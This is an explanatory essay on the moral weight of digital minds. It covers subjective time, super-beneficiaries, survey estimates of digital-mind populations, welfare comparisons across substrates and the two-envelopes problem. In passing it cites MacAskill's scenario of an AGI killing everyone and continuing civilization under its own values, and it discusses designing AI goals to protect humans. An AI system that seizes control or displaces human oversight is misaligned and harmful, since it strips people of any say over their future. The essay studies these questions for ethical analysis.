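Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) states the first argument. If two experiences are exactly alike for the people who have them, they have the same value. A five-minute pain at normal subjective speed is exactly like a ten-minute pain at half that speed, so the two pains are equally bad.

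Mogensen asks what it means for Simone's copies to be unable to tell their lives apart. To check, you have to compare their experiences at corresponding moments, which requires deciding which moments correspond. If you match them by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart, because ten minutes after the start one copy is a newborn and the other may be a teenager. If you match them by subjective time, you have already assumed that subjective time is the right measure.

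A neutral test would be whether there is any way to pair up the moments, one to one, so that nobody could tell the two in each pair apart. Simone's copies pass this test, but Mogensen argues that experiences can pass it without being equally bad.

He imagines a very simple mind that feels a constant pain for one second and then stops existing. It remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. A second mind of the same kind feels the same pain for two seconds. You can pair each moment *t* in the first pain with the moment 2*t* in the second, so that every moment in either pain has exactly one partner. For example, the moment a quarter of a second into the first pain is paired with the moment half a second into the second. Since the pain never changes, the two moments in each pair feel exactly alike. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse, because it is the same pain for twice as long.

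A commenter on Mogensen's post suspected that the pairing was a trick, since you can also pair every number between 0 and 1 with a number between 0 and 2, even though the two ranges differ in length. Mogensen answered that his test also requires that the subject be unable to tell the paired moments apart. With that requirement, he thinks the test is a reasonable account of what it means for two experiences to be indistinguishable.

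His example refutes the principle that indistinguishable experiences are always equally bad, if this is the right test for it. It is much weaker evidence that subjective time is the wrong measure. The two simple minds run at the same speed, so the longer pain lasts twice as long both subjectively and by the clock, and people who care about subjective time agree that it is worse. Vacchablogga makes a similar point about the argument that a longer pain is simply more pain. That argument holds only if everything else is equal, which isn't the case when subjective speeds differ.

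Mogensen could change the example so that the two-second mind is the one-second mind running at half speed. Then it would be a real test, but it would no longer be obvious that the longer pain is worse, because whether slowing a mind down makes its pain worse is the question about Simone. So the example removes one argument that the copies' lives are equal without giving us a reason to think they are unequal.

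The pairing also depends on time being continuous. If one pain consists of ten separate states and another of 20, nobody can pair their states one to one, so the states of the longer pain fail the test while those of Simone's copies still pass. This doesn't settle the matter, because each state might last for a while and so contain infinitely many moments to pair up. But it suggests that supporters of subjective time should compare the states of an experience rather than its moments.

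#### The same computation

The other argument for equality is that each run of the simulation performs the same computation. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, specifies which state follows which but not how long each one takes. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the time it takes should not affect what its experiences are like.

Mogensen replies that leaving duration out of a computational model doesn't show that duration is irrelevant to the mind. Experience happens in time, so a model without time is incomplete. Critics of computational theories have long complained about this omission, and defenders usually answer by adding assumptions about how long each operation takes.

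His supporters and critics can both accept this. But the argument about computation is only one way to defend the intuition about Simone, and some other defenses don't involve computers.

### Two brains and a slow processor

Two identical brains could go through the same physical events, but with everything happening twice as fast in one of them. Its signals would travel at double the speed, its neurons would fire twice as often, and the whole episode would take half the time. Many people will think the two episodes are equally painful, whatever they believe about computation. These people deny premise 5, because they think this judgment is itself a good reason to care about subjective time.

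Mogensen can repeat his reply that describing the two episodes only by the order of events leaves out time, so no one can infer from the description that time makes no difference. But people who find the case persuasive don't have to infer anything from a description. They may simply find it hard to believe that a pain gets worse when everything in it happens more slowly. Mogensen has no argument that this judgment is false. He doesn't need one if the burden of proof is on the other side, but it isn't clear why it should be. Anyone who thinks that slowing a brain down makes its pain worse also has to explain why, and "it lasts longer" will satisfy only people who already think that how bad a pain is depends on how long it lasts in clock time.

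Another commenter on Mogensen's post disputes the assumption, in the argument about Simone, that a slower run contains a longer experience. When you lower a processor's clock speed, signals move through it as fast as before, but it waits longer before starting the next step. Suppose each step takes one nanosecond and a pain takes a billion steps. At full speed, the pain lasts one second. At a tenth of the speed, the processor waits nine nanoseconds after each step, so the pain is spread over ten seconds but contains only one second of activity. If nothing is conscious while the processor waits, the extra nine seconds are like a dreamless sleep and make the pain no worse.

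This objection implies that the two runs contain equal amounts of pain even by the clock, so Simone's case is no longer a reason to prefer subjective time. Mogensen recognizes in a footnote that gaps in consciousness could have this effect. The objection contradicts none of Mogensen's five premises, but it applies only to one processor at two settings, not to a machine whose signals travel faster than a brain's. It also assumes that experience stops between steps, but a processor keeps its state while it waits, and an experience might continue in the meantime.

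### Counting instead of timing

If minds consist of separate states, perhaps we should add up the states and ignore how long they last. People who take this view deny premise 4.

The total welfare depends on what counts as one state. A third commenter proposes a mind with a single bit, which is unconscious at 0 and has one unit of welfare at 1. It goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1, for a total of 2 units. If it runs at half speed, each state occurs twice, giving 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and a total of 4. Slowing the mind down doubles its welfare, just as it would if we measured by the clock, because the commenter counts a new state at every tick of physical time. Anyone who wants to measure welfare by subjective time has to count each state once, no matter how many ticks it lasts, and defend that way of counting.

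The researcher Michael St. Jules offers a better defense. Mogensen assumes that each frame of pain lasts for some amount of time, but St. Jules supposes that frames take no time and have gaps between them. Any pain would then last zero seconds in total by the clock, although it is real and has to count for something. The only sensible way left to measure it would be to count frames, so twice as many frames would mean twice as much pain, without any upper limit. Mogensen calls this an interesting objection, and his first reaction is that it may reflect a more general oddity of things that have zero size but aren't nothing, such as outcomes that are possible but have a probability of zero.

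St. Jules admits that it's hard to find instantaneous frames in a brain, because even the firing of a neuron takes time and may not happen at an exact moment. He suggests that there may be no fact about how to weigh continuous minds against minds with frames, or that we might give the pain of continuous minds infinitely more weight. Most people would find either answer hard to accept, which gives some support to Mogensen's original objection to counting.

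### How much is happening to someone

The fullest reply to Mogensen is Kalish's thesis, *The Subject in Subjective Time*. Kalish accepts the theory that felt duration depends on the speed of thought but rejects premise 3, that this speed is irrelevant to how bad a pain is.

Kalish starts with a case from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade and remember that your whole life so far was a game that took only a few minutes. Compare three such games:

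- In the first, the machine speeds up your brain, and you live through decades in a few minutes.
- In the second, you play for a few minutes at normal speed.
- In the third, you also play for a few minutes at normal speed, but the machine gives you false memories of decades.

The first game seems to matter far more to your life than the others. It contains no more experience than the second when measured by the clock, and it leaves you with the same memories as the third when you wake up. Kalish can't believe that a life in the first game counts for only a few minutes, especially if that life contained great suffering.

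A thought experiment in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* seems to support the same conclusion. He asks readers to imagine living the life of every person who will ever exist, one after another. If one of those lives were a fast upload's, you would presumably prepare for as much time as it felt like, not for the few minutes it took by the clock. Kalish once thought this justified measuring by subjective time, but now thinks it only shifts the question to why it is reasonable to care about subjective time when you look ahead to your own lives.

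The thesis then offers two explanations. According to the first, when Mogensen asks people about faster thoughts, they usually imagine a racing mind, which doesn't seem to make a pain worse. But if you sped up more and more of someone's thinking, at some point her thoughts would stop seeming to race and the world would seem to slow down. Kalish suggests that you would then have sped up the person herself, not just some of her thoughts.

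This matters on what Kalish calls the subject view, which holds that welfare is valuable only because it is good or bad for someone. On the alternative, the container view, welfare is valuable in its own right and people are merely where it is found. The container view leads naturally to adding up welfare over clock time:

**total welfare = ∫ E(t) dt**

Here E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time *t*. The subject view also takes account of how much of the subject's mental life goes by in each moment, which Kalish writes as T′(t):

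**total welfare = ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt**

If your mind runs at normal speed, T′(t) is 1, and both formulas give −50 for a pain of −5 that lasts ten minutes. If your mind runs twice as fast, T′(t) is 2, and the second formula gives −100.

Kalish reports Mogensen's reply that we may be our feelings and not our thoughts. A machine that thought but felt nothing would seem hollow, and nothing would matter to it. If the subject is the stream of feelings, speeding up the thoughts doesn't create more of the subject. Kalish has some sympathy with this view and so turns to the second explanation, which concerns measurement.

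Kalish sees no reason to measure experience differently from other brain processes, especially for people who think that experience is nothing more than such processes. A brain run twice as fast processes twice as many hormone molecules in an hour, and its neurons fire twice as many times. Nobody says that a slow brain has processed more hormone because each molecule took longer. Yet measuring pain by the clock treats experience that way, because it gives the same weight to a snapshot of each moment.

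This is a good challenge, but the comparison can also go the other way. A factory that runs twice as fast makes twice as many cars in an hour, while a lamp that burns for an hour is lit for an hour no matter what happens inside it. A faster mind has more pain if pain is like the cars, but if pain is like the light, the clock measures it correctly. The hormone example shows that pain could be like the cars, but not that it is. Kalish admits that several problems remain, including Mogensen's example of a constant pain, in which nothing seems to happen that anyone could count.

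### Seventy percent or twenty

Schukraft gave a 70% chance that animals differ in subjective speed in a way that matters morally. In his forum post, Mogensen puts the chance at 10–30%, though he says his view isn't very stable or well considered. His estimate is lower because he thinks such differences are less likely to matter, not because he has more doubts that they exist.

The two figures are easier to compare if you treat each as the probability that the differences exist multiplied by the probability that they matter if they do. Schukraft's definition of the claim mentions only how fast some animals' experience is compared with others', so in giving 70% he almost takes it for granted that the differences matter. If Mogensen agrees that there is a 70% chance that they exist, his range of 10% to 30% implies a 14% to 43% chance that they matter (0.10 ÷ 0.70 to 0.30 ÷ 0.70). New experiments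 on birds or bees could change both men's estimates of the first probability, but they would do little to resolve their disagreement about the second.

Mogensen also gives indirect effects less weight in his estimate than it might seem. He accepts that animals with fast minds might feel more intense pain or spend more of their clock time in pain, and either would matter even if felt duration doesn't. But he knows of no good evidence for either so far.

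A probability as low as 14% is hard to justify from his arguments alone. They show that the analogy with intensity fails and that nobody has a satisfying theory of why felt duration matters, but they do little to weaken the judgment about the two brains. Someone who finds that judgment compelling can accept nearly everything else in his paper and still think that a faster mind probably suffers more in an hour.

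## Digital minds and the size of their claims

Schukraft doubted that any animal's subjective speed was more than about ten times a human's, but a mind running on computer hardware could be thousands of times as fast as ours. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe nine reasons, including speed, why a digital mind's interests might add up to far more than a person's.

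Shulman and Bostrom start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to utilitarianism. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose, so a utilitarian would apparently have to give it everything. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times as good as the best human life, but it's easy to imagine millions of lives. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could outnumber humans and also each benefit more than a human does.

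Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being from given resources than a human can. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human, so its interests would count for more than equally strong human interests. Kagan thinks a being could have a higher status than humans. Someone who disagrees still can't dismiss super-beneficiaries, because their claims would be enormous even if they had the same status as us.

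### More well-being from the same resources

Copying is the simplest way digital minds could come to have very large moral claims. A company that has one digital mind can make another whenever it has spare hardware, so the population could grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. The company might also delete old versions as soon as better ones came out. Vast numbers of minds capable of long lives would then die young, and anyone who considers that a serious loss has a reason to use resources to keep them running.

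It's unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If they are right, running a second copy of a mind in pain doubles the pain, whether or not the copy is a new person.

Digital minds may also be cheap to sustain. They don't need housing or food, and virtual goods usually cost less than physical ones. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 months of digital life for each month of human life.

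Computer chips already cycle millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Doubling the speed would at first take roughly twice as much hardware, so a digital mind could keep buying more subjective years of life, which a rich human can't do. The speed route assumes that subjective time is the right measure of a life, which Mogensen disputes, but the other eight routes don't depend on that assumption.

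Engineers could also design minds to feel better than we do. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, boredom wears down most other pleasures, and a designer could remove both limits. Designers might even create pleasures stronger than any humans can feel. An animal in a fire can lose all its future offspring within seconds, but no meal or mating can add nearly as many that quickly. Evolution would therefore favor extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, and engineers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. (If this is right, there's also reason to doubt that a hen's best feelings are as good as her worst are bad, which Rethink Priorities assumed in its calculation for cage-free hens.) Someone could use the same skills to build minds that suffer more than any animal can.

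If welfare consists of satisfied desires, providing it to a digital mind could take almost no resources. The mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers would exclude such a pointless desire, but a designer could instead make the mind want love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy those desires in a virtual world. A desire a thousand times as strong as a human's is harder to make sense of. Economists usually define the strength of a preference only relative to the same individual's other preferences, so multiplying all of them by a thousand wouldn't change the individual's behavior. Comparing two individuals requires another standard, and one that gives everyone's preferences equal weight might count a thermostat's as much as a person's.

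If welfare also includes goods such as knowledge and achievement, digital minds could surpass us in those too, for example by pursuing enormously complex projects without losing interest.

The last route is size. Suppose a budget pays for either 1,000 small minds, each with one unit of welfare, or one giant mind that costs 1,000 times as much as each of them. If welfare rises with the square root of cost, the giant has about 32 units, compared with 1,000 for the small minds combined. If welfare rises with cost to the power of 1.5, the giant has about 31,600. The exponent determines which option produces more welfare, as it did in the comparison of insects and chickens. Human-sized minds would be the best use of the money only if welfare per unit of cost happened to peak at our size, which would be a suspicious coincidence.

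Shulman and Bostrom say that having nine routes to their conclusion makes it more robust. The variety does protect against mistakes about what welfare is, because if one route fails, the others remain. But most of the routes matter only if computers can have experiences, and adding more routes doesn't make that more likely.

### A problem for more than utilitarians

Many people believe that nobody has to give everything they own to whoever would benefit most, and that it would be wrong to take it from them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these people still face the problem, because they usually accept that the state should help its members without discrimination, that each adult should have a vote, and that people may decide for themselves how many children to have.

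Suppose a country of 10 million people spends $100 billion a year on a basic income, or $10,000 per person. It then extends the payment to 1,000 digital minds, whose number doubles every month. After 20 months there are about 1.05 billion of them, and splitting the same budget equally gives each person and digital mind about $94 a year. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a human would starve. Allocating the money according to how much good it does would be even worse for people, because the same sum could buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. If everyone had one vote, the digital minds would also have about 99% of the votes.

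One response is never to create such minds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have reason to oppose beings whose claims would override their own. This fits the view that morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people. But the strict form of this view implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, so most people would accept only a weaker version. The view also offers no help once the digital minds exist.

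Another response is to favor humans openly, as states now favor their own citizens over poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. An appeal to social ties is less objectionable, but it doesn't reliably favor humans. Someone may be closer to a digital assistant she has worked with for ten years than to a stranger on another continent.

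### How soon, and how many?

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They asked about computer systems that have experiences and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that anyone will ever create one. The median estimate was 20% that one would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

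Respondents also estimated how quickly digital minds would multiply if the first one were a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Humans with the same total capacity for welfare | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, excluding "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 498 |

The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or longer. Those who expected a fast start often pointed out that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains the first digital mind could immediately run many. The five-year figure for a billion humans also depends on the assumption that someone builds a digital mind by 2040. This assumption favors rapid growth because, if it holds, digital minds are probably not very hard to build.

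Few respondents expected individual super-beneficiaries, minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, to matter much at first. The median estimate was that these minds would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Most respondents thought digital lives would be neutral or good on the whole, but 20% expected them to be bad.

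Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part in their survey. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among researchers on AI and on digital minds, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. The forecasters' skepticism is a reason to lower the estimates, but it's hard to say by how much, since nobody has a record of correct predictions about consciousness.

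Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids consciousness altogether. He counts AI systems that have traits people associate with minds:

- consistent goals
- a stable personality
- the ability to act in a complex environment
- the ability to learn and grow
- general intelligence

A system doesn't need all five traits to qualify. Shiller scores each trait from 1 to 3, squares the total and divides the result by 225, the highest possible square. A virtual friend has a total of 14, which makes it 87% "minded," while an AI researcher has a total of 9, which makes it 36% minded.

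He then estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. First, he goes through more than a dozen possible uses, from therapists to military drones, and guesses when each product will become viable and how many customers will adopt it. Second, he projects the world's supply of computing power, assumes that some share of it goes to digital minds, and divides that share by the amount one mind requires. The last column of the table uses his moderate projection of computing power and assumes that 0.01% of it goes to digital minds, each needing about as much as a small language model from 2023.

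| Year | By use, median | By use, mean | By use, high | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion |

The mean for 2030 is 55 times the median because of a few unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of simulated people or office workers. Shiller gets the median column by adding the medians for each use, which probably understates the median of the total when the estimates are this lopsided. He gets the high column by assuming that every use reaches its upper limit at once, which overstates how high the total is likely to go.

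The two methods give roughly similar estimates, but the second could have given almost any number, depending on the computing power assumed for each mind. If each mind needs as much as a human brain, which Shiller puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the estimate for 2050 falls from 2.3 billion minds to about 3 million.

That figure for the brain also provides a check on the survey. A billion brain-sized minds would need 10²⁴ operations per second, about 13% of the world's supply in 2035 under Shiller's moderate projection. A trillion would need about 30 times the supply he projects for 2050. The respondents' figure of a billion is therefore feasible if demand is high enough, but their figure of a trillion would require either much faster hardware growth or minds that run far more efficiently than brains.

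The number of minds may also be a poor guide to how much is at stake. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, while an AI researcher works all year at ten times human speed. When he weights minds by their active time and their score, one researcher counts as much as 116 friends. If he measures active time by the clock and ignores the extra speed, one researcher counts as much as 12.

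### Is the machine worse off than the hen?

Even if a digital mind and a hen are both suffering, anyone comparing their welfare still has to judge which is suffering more. Fischer and Sebo (2023) explain in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* why this is harder than comparing a hen with a pig.

Doctors can compare two patients' pain by asking each to rate it from 1 to 10, since they can reasonably assume that human bodies work in similar ways. Researchers can't ask a hen and a pig to do this, but both animals inherited their nervous systems from common ancestors, and pain probably has a similar function in each, so it makes some sense to judge its intensity by brain structure or behavior. An AI system's states might differ from any animal's in origin, structure and function. If a program has a state that makes it avoid something, nobody knows whether that state involves pain or how intense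 the pain would be.

Comparing the welfare of different kinds of minds is difficult because it requires a common scale. Fischer and Sebo suppose that an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% of the way to its worst state is at −0.09, and an ant halfway to its worst is at −0.0045, so the elephant is 20 times worse off. If the ant were a robot, someone might still work out that it was halfway to its worst state, but would have no idea how far below zero its worst state was on the common scale.

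They think the problem may still be solvable, for four reasons. First, people once doubted that anyone could compare welfare between two humans, and later between species, but in both cases researchers found methods good enough for some purposes. Second, rough comparisons are often enough. To judge a policy that improves life for both hens and robots, we need to know only what is good for each. Third, AI systems may be able to describe their experiences, which hens cannot do. Fourth, according to some theories, welfare depends on things that are easier to observe than feelings, such as whether an individual gets what it wants.

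The second reason is the strongest. The first assumes the next problem will resemble the earlier ones, but those could be solved because humans and animals share so much. The third depends on trusting what AI systems report. A system that learned language from human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, and Fischer and Sebo accept that skepticism is reasonable for now. They also concede that pain in silicon, if it exists, could be so different in kind from ours that there is no fact about which is worse. They recommend studying both how to make such comparisons and how to treat AI systems fairly without them.

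### Welfare without consciousness

A digital mind might have something at stake even if it feels nothing. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, develops an argument for this possibility that has nothing to do with felt duration:

1. It is good for you to get something you want, provided the desire involves a positive emotion.
2. Any being that can have something good for it can be better or worse off.
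3. Emotions don't have to be conscious.
4. So a being that isn't conscious could be better or worse off.

The condition about emotion in the first premise is Mogensen's main addition. If you leave the last slice of pizza because you don't want to be the person who takes it, you do what you most want, yet you seem to give something up. This is because you are enthusiastic about the pizza and not about etiquette. Without the condition, the argument would also imply that corporations matter for their own sake, since they have goals and act on them. Hardly anyone thinks they do.

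For the third premise, Mogensen cites experiments in which people saw a happy or an angry face too briefly to notice. They reported no change in how they felt, but if they were thirsty, the face affected how much of a drink they poured and drank. He also borrows a story from Kagan about a planet of robots that have families and make art but aren't conscious. A scientist is about to cut open a robot child while its mother begs him to stop. Kagan and Mogensen both find it wrong to go ahead, and Mogensen thinks the mother's apparent emotion is what moves us.

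The experiments give the view limited support, because they suggest that a conscious person can have an emotion she isn't aware of, but not that a being with no consciousness could have emotions. Mogensen puts little weight on the story, since it's hard to picture a desperate mother without picturing her feelings. He claims only that the view deserves at least modest credence. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of 10% that a computer system could have welfare without experience.

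The argument may apply better to flies than to chatbots. Flies stay agitated for tens of seconds after a shadow like an attacking bird's repeatedly passes overhead, and an anti-anxiety drug makes flies more willing to explore open spaces. These behaviors look something like emotion, whether or not flies are conscious. But many theories hold that emotions involve sensing changes in one's own body, and a language model has no body. Mogensen allows that those theories may describe only how emotions work in animals.

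### MacAskill on living with digital beings

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that even if an AGI killed everyone, civilization would continue in digital form under the AGI's values. In his later essays, he expects societies to give digital beings too few rights.

By 2025, MacAskill took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He told 80,000 Hours that companies were trying to build it with no vision of how people could live ethically alongside "trillions of AI beings." He said he had "no clue what that good society looks like" either.

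The interview was about *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, which includes digital beings that deserve moral consideration among the challenges of rapid AI progress. The paper considers what would happen if AI produced a century's worth of new technology in a decade while human institutions kept their usual pace. Britain took 26 years to end slavery after ending its slave trade. At ten times the usual speed, 26 years' worth of technological change would happen in under three years, and a legislature might still be debating whether the first digital minds in its country could feel anything.

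MacAskill thinks people can leave many, but not all, of these problems to superintelligent AI. The moral status of digital minds seems like a bad one to leave, because the systems giving the advice might be the ones whose status is in question.

### Would people come last?

Sebo argues for including digital minds in the moral circle before anyone is sure that they have welfare. He and Fischer hold that a non-negligible chance of welfare is enough to include a being, even if it probably has none. Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long have argued that the chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030 is well above 0.1%, a figure they chose to be generous to skeptics. If 0.1% is enough to require some consideration, AI systems should start to receive it within a few years.

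That is a modest demand, since a being can receive some consideration and still rank below others. But the reasoning may support much larger demands. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that Sebo and Jonathan Birch both rely on principles that could rank humans near the bottom, but avoid saying so.

Their calculation for insects starts with a population of about 10¹⁹. If each insect can feel a millionth as much as a human, together they matter as much as 10 trillion people, or about 1,250 times as much as all humans alive. If there is only a 10% chance that insects feel anything, they still matter about 125 times as much. The argument for AI doesn't depend on large numbers, because many philosophers think that any being that can deliberate as well as a human deserves at least equal rights, and AI systems may soon do so.

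For such conflicts, Birch proposes taking precautions in proportion to the risk and letting panels of citizens decide what is proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that human panels will favor humans. If seats were assigned to species according to their numbers, their probability of sentience and how much they can feel, insects would have more than a hundred representatives for every human representative.

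Sebo takes four views seriously without fully endorsing them:

- that insects and AI systems matter for their own sake
- that every being that matters has an equal stake in its life
- that stakes add up across individuals
- that equal interests count equally, whatever the species or material

If all four are true, we should spare two ants from a runaway trolley rather than one human stranger. Suppose each has only a 20% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is then 0.16%, but ten million ants would still have the expected weight of 16,000 people. Sebo calls a related problem "Pascal's bugging," in which a tiny chance that microbes are sentient outweighs everything else because there are so many microbes.

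He avoids the radical conclusions mostly on practical grounds. People know more about how to help those near them, have special duties to family and to anyone they have harmed, and can't help others for long unless they look after themselves. Insects may also have bad lives, so having more of them might not be an improvement. He favors policies that help both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. He adds that humans might have a duty to devote most of their resources to nonhumans if they ever become able to do so sustainably.

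Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why his principles allow people to assume that their own needs come first. They compare his advice to telling a murderous slaveowner to beat his slaves a little less.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because everyone knew how to stop beating slaves, whereas nobody knows how to improve the lives of 10¹⁹ insects. Sebo's practical grounds are good reasons not to reorganize society around ants today. But they don't apply to the trolley case, where the choice is simple and the human is a stranger. The charge is justified there because, according to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Sebo never says in his book what to do in such a case.

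Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say that people should accept the radical conclusion. Someone who finds it absurd can reject one of the principles that lead to it, but has to say which. For insects, there are several claims one could reject, including the claim that each insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity to feel. It's harder to find one to reject for an AI system that at least equals us in every ability we value. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient to think that a threshold of moral status places humans above all other animals but that no higher threshold could ever place an AI system above us.

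### Proposals for sharing

Shulman and Bostrom think the conflict may be much less severe in practice than in principle. They compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

- A: humans get everything.
- B: super-beneficiaries get everything.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Someone who wants the greatest total welfare will consider C about 99.99% as good as B. Ordinary people might consider it at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything people have now. So both sides have good reason to give up some chance of their favorite outcome to make C more likely, especially if they aren't sure their moral view is right.

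The human share under option C is small as a percentage, but a hundred times today's wealth could support an enormous number of happy digital minds, and a strict utilitarian would still regret spending it on humans. Option C appeals mainly to people who have some doubts about utilitarianism or who expect a fight if they refuse to share. None of the three options sets anything aside for animals, though Shulman and Bostrom want the eventual arrangement to protect them.

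Making the arrangement last would be harder, since digital minds would soon outnumber humans and be much faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing each rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to put up money for each child's support. If people could clone themselves before an election, each might have to share one vote with their clones. By this test, similar rules for digital minds would not be discrimination.

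Shulman and Bostrom's boldest suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humanity's share. That resembles genetically engineering children to be obedient, which many people would find wrong. They reply that a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers have to give an AI system some goals. They also think that a mild preference for respecting humans needn't cause the mind inner conflict.

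This is a reasonable defense of choosing a digital mind's goals, but the mind's later agreement isn't enough to justify the arrangement, because its designers produced that agreement too. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass, with every copy consenting. They therefore say that nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

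They also point out that digital societies might have wars and revolutions on their own timescale. If a society running at 1,000 times human speed had one upheaval every 200 subjective years, it would have five each calendar year. A person who lived to 80 would have to keep her share through 400 upheavals.

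## How differences in subjective speed change the ranking

Someone who is unsure whether subjective time matters can average the two views, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose a mind runs at *r* times human speed, and *c* is her credence, or degree of confidence, that subjective time is the right measure. If subjective time counts, an hour of pain in that mind is as bad as *r* hours of equally intense human pain. If clock time counts, it is as bad as one hour. Its expected weight, in human hours, is then:

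**expected weight = c × r + (1 − c)**

The table uses credences of 0.2 and 0.7, which are close to Mogensen's and Schukraft's figures for animals. The speeds are illustrative.

| Mind | Speed (r) | Weight of an hour at c = 0.2 | Weight of an hour at c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.475 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bee | 5 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Digital mind | 1,000 | 201 | 700 |

Doubt about whether subjective time is the right measure reduces the extra weight of a fast mind but doesn't remove it. Even with a 1% credence in subjective time, an hour of the digital mind's pain weighs 11 times as much as an hour of a human's, or about 10,000 times as much if the mind runs a million times as fast as ours. For slow minds, the same doubt sets a minimum. If *c* is the credence in subjective time, a turtle's hour weighs at least 1 − *c* times as much as a human's, however slowly its mind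 runs, because it counts in full if clock time is the right measure.

The credence *c* has to cover more doubts for a bee than for a digital mind. Nobody knows whether a bee's mind is fast, but an engineer can look up how fast a program runs. Kalish argues in *The Subject in Subjective Time* that a conscious program's experience has to keep pace with the program. If someone slowed down a simulated person while she was talking to you, and her experience didn't slow down too, she would experience parts of the conversation before they happened. If Kalish is right, the main doubt about a conscious digital mind's speed is whether it matters morally, so *c* should be somewhat higher for a digital mind than for a bee.

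Doubt about *r* itself is easier to handle, because we can average over its possible values. If a bee is equally likely to run at 2 or 10 times human speed, the average is 6. At a credence of 0.7, an hour for the bee then counts as much as 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 = 4.5 human hours.

### The two-envelopes problem

These weights use an hour of human pain as the unit. With an hour of the digital mind's pain as the unit instead, a human hour is worth 0.001 if subjective time counts and 1 if clock time does. If your credence that subjective time counts is still 0.7, the expected value of a human hour is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3007, so the digital mind is worth 1 ÷ 0.3007, or about 3.3 humans, rather than 700. At a credence of 0.2, the same change of unit lowers its weight from 201 humans to about 1.25.

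The problem is named after a puzzle about two envelopes, one holding twice as much money as the other. You pick one. The other seems equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times what you have, so you should apparently switch. But the same reasoning would then lead you to switch back.

Changing the unit can't put one human ahead of one equally sentient fast mind, because both views give the fast mind's hour at least as much weight. But it can change the answer when one fast mind is weighed against several humans. Suppose you can spare either one digital mind or 50 humans an hour of equally intense pain. In human units, the digital mind is worth 201 or 700 people, depending on your credence, so you should help it. In the digital mind's units, it is worth only 1.25 or 3.3 people, so you should help the humans. The choice of unit therefore decides whom you should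 help, whether you side with Schukraft or Mogensen.

Brian Tomasik describes a similar problem in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In his example, you can spare either one human or two elephants a brief pain, and you think it equally likely that every individual counts the same and that individuals count in proportion to their neurons. (Tomasik uses an outdated estimate that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human.) The pair of elephants is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 humans on average. But if you use the pair as the unit, the human is worth 1.25 pairs on average. You therefore seem to have a reason to switch, whichever you planned to help.

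Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when the doubt is purely factual. Suppose you are sure that happiness consists of neurons firing in certain parts of the brain, and you have measured this firing in humans but not in elephants. The human's value is then 1 whatever you learn about elephants. If the two elephants together are equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 2, their average value of 1.25 is a real reason to favor them.

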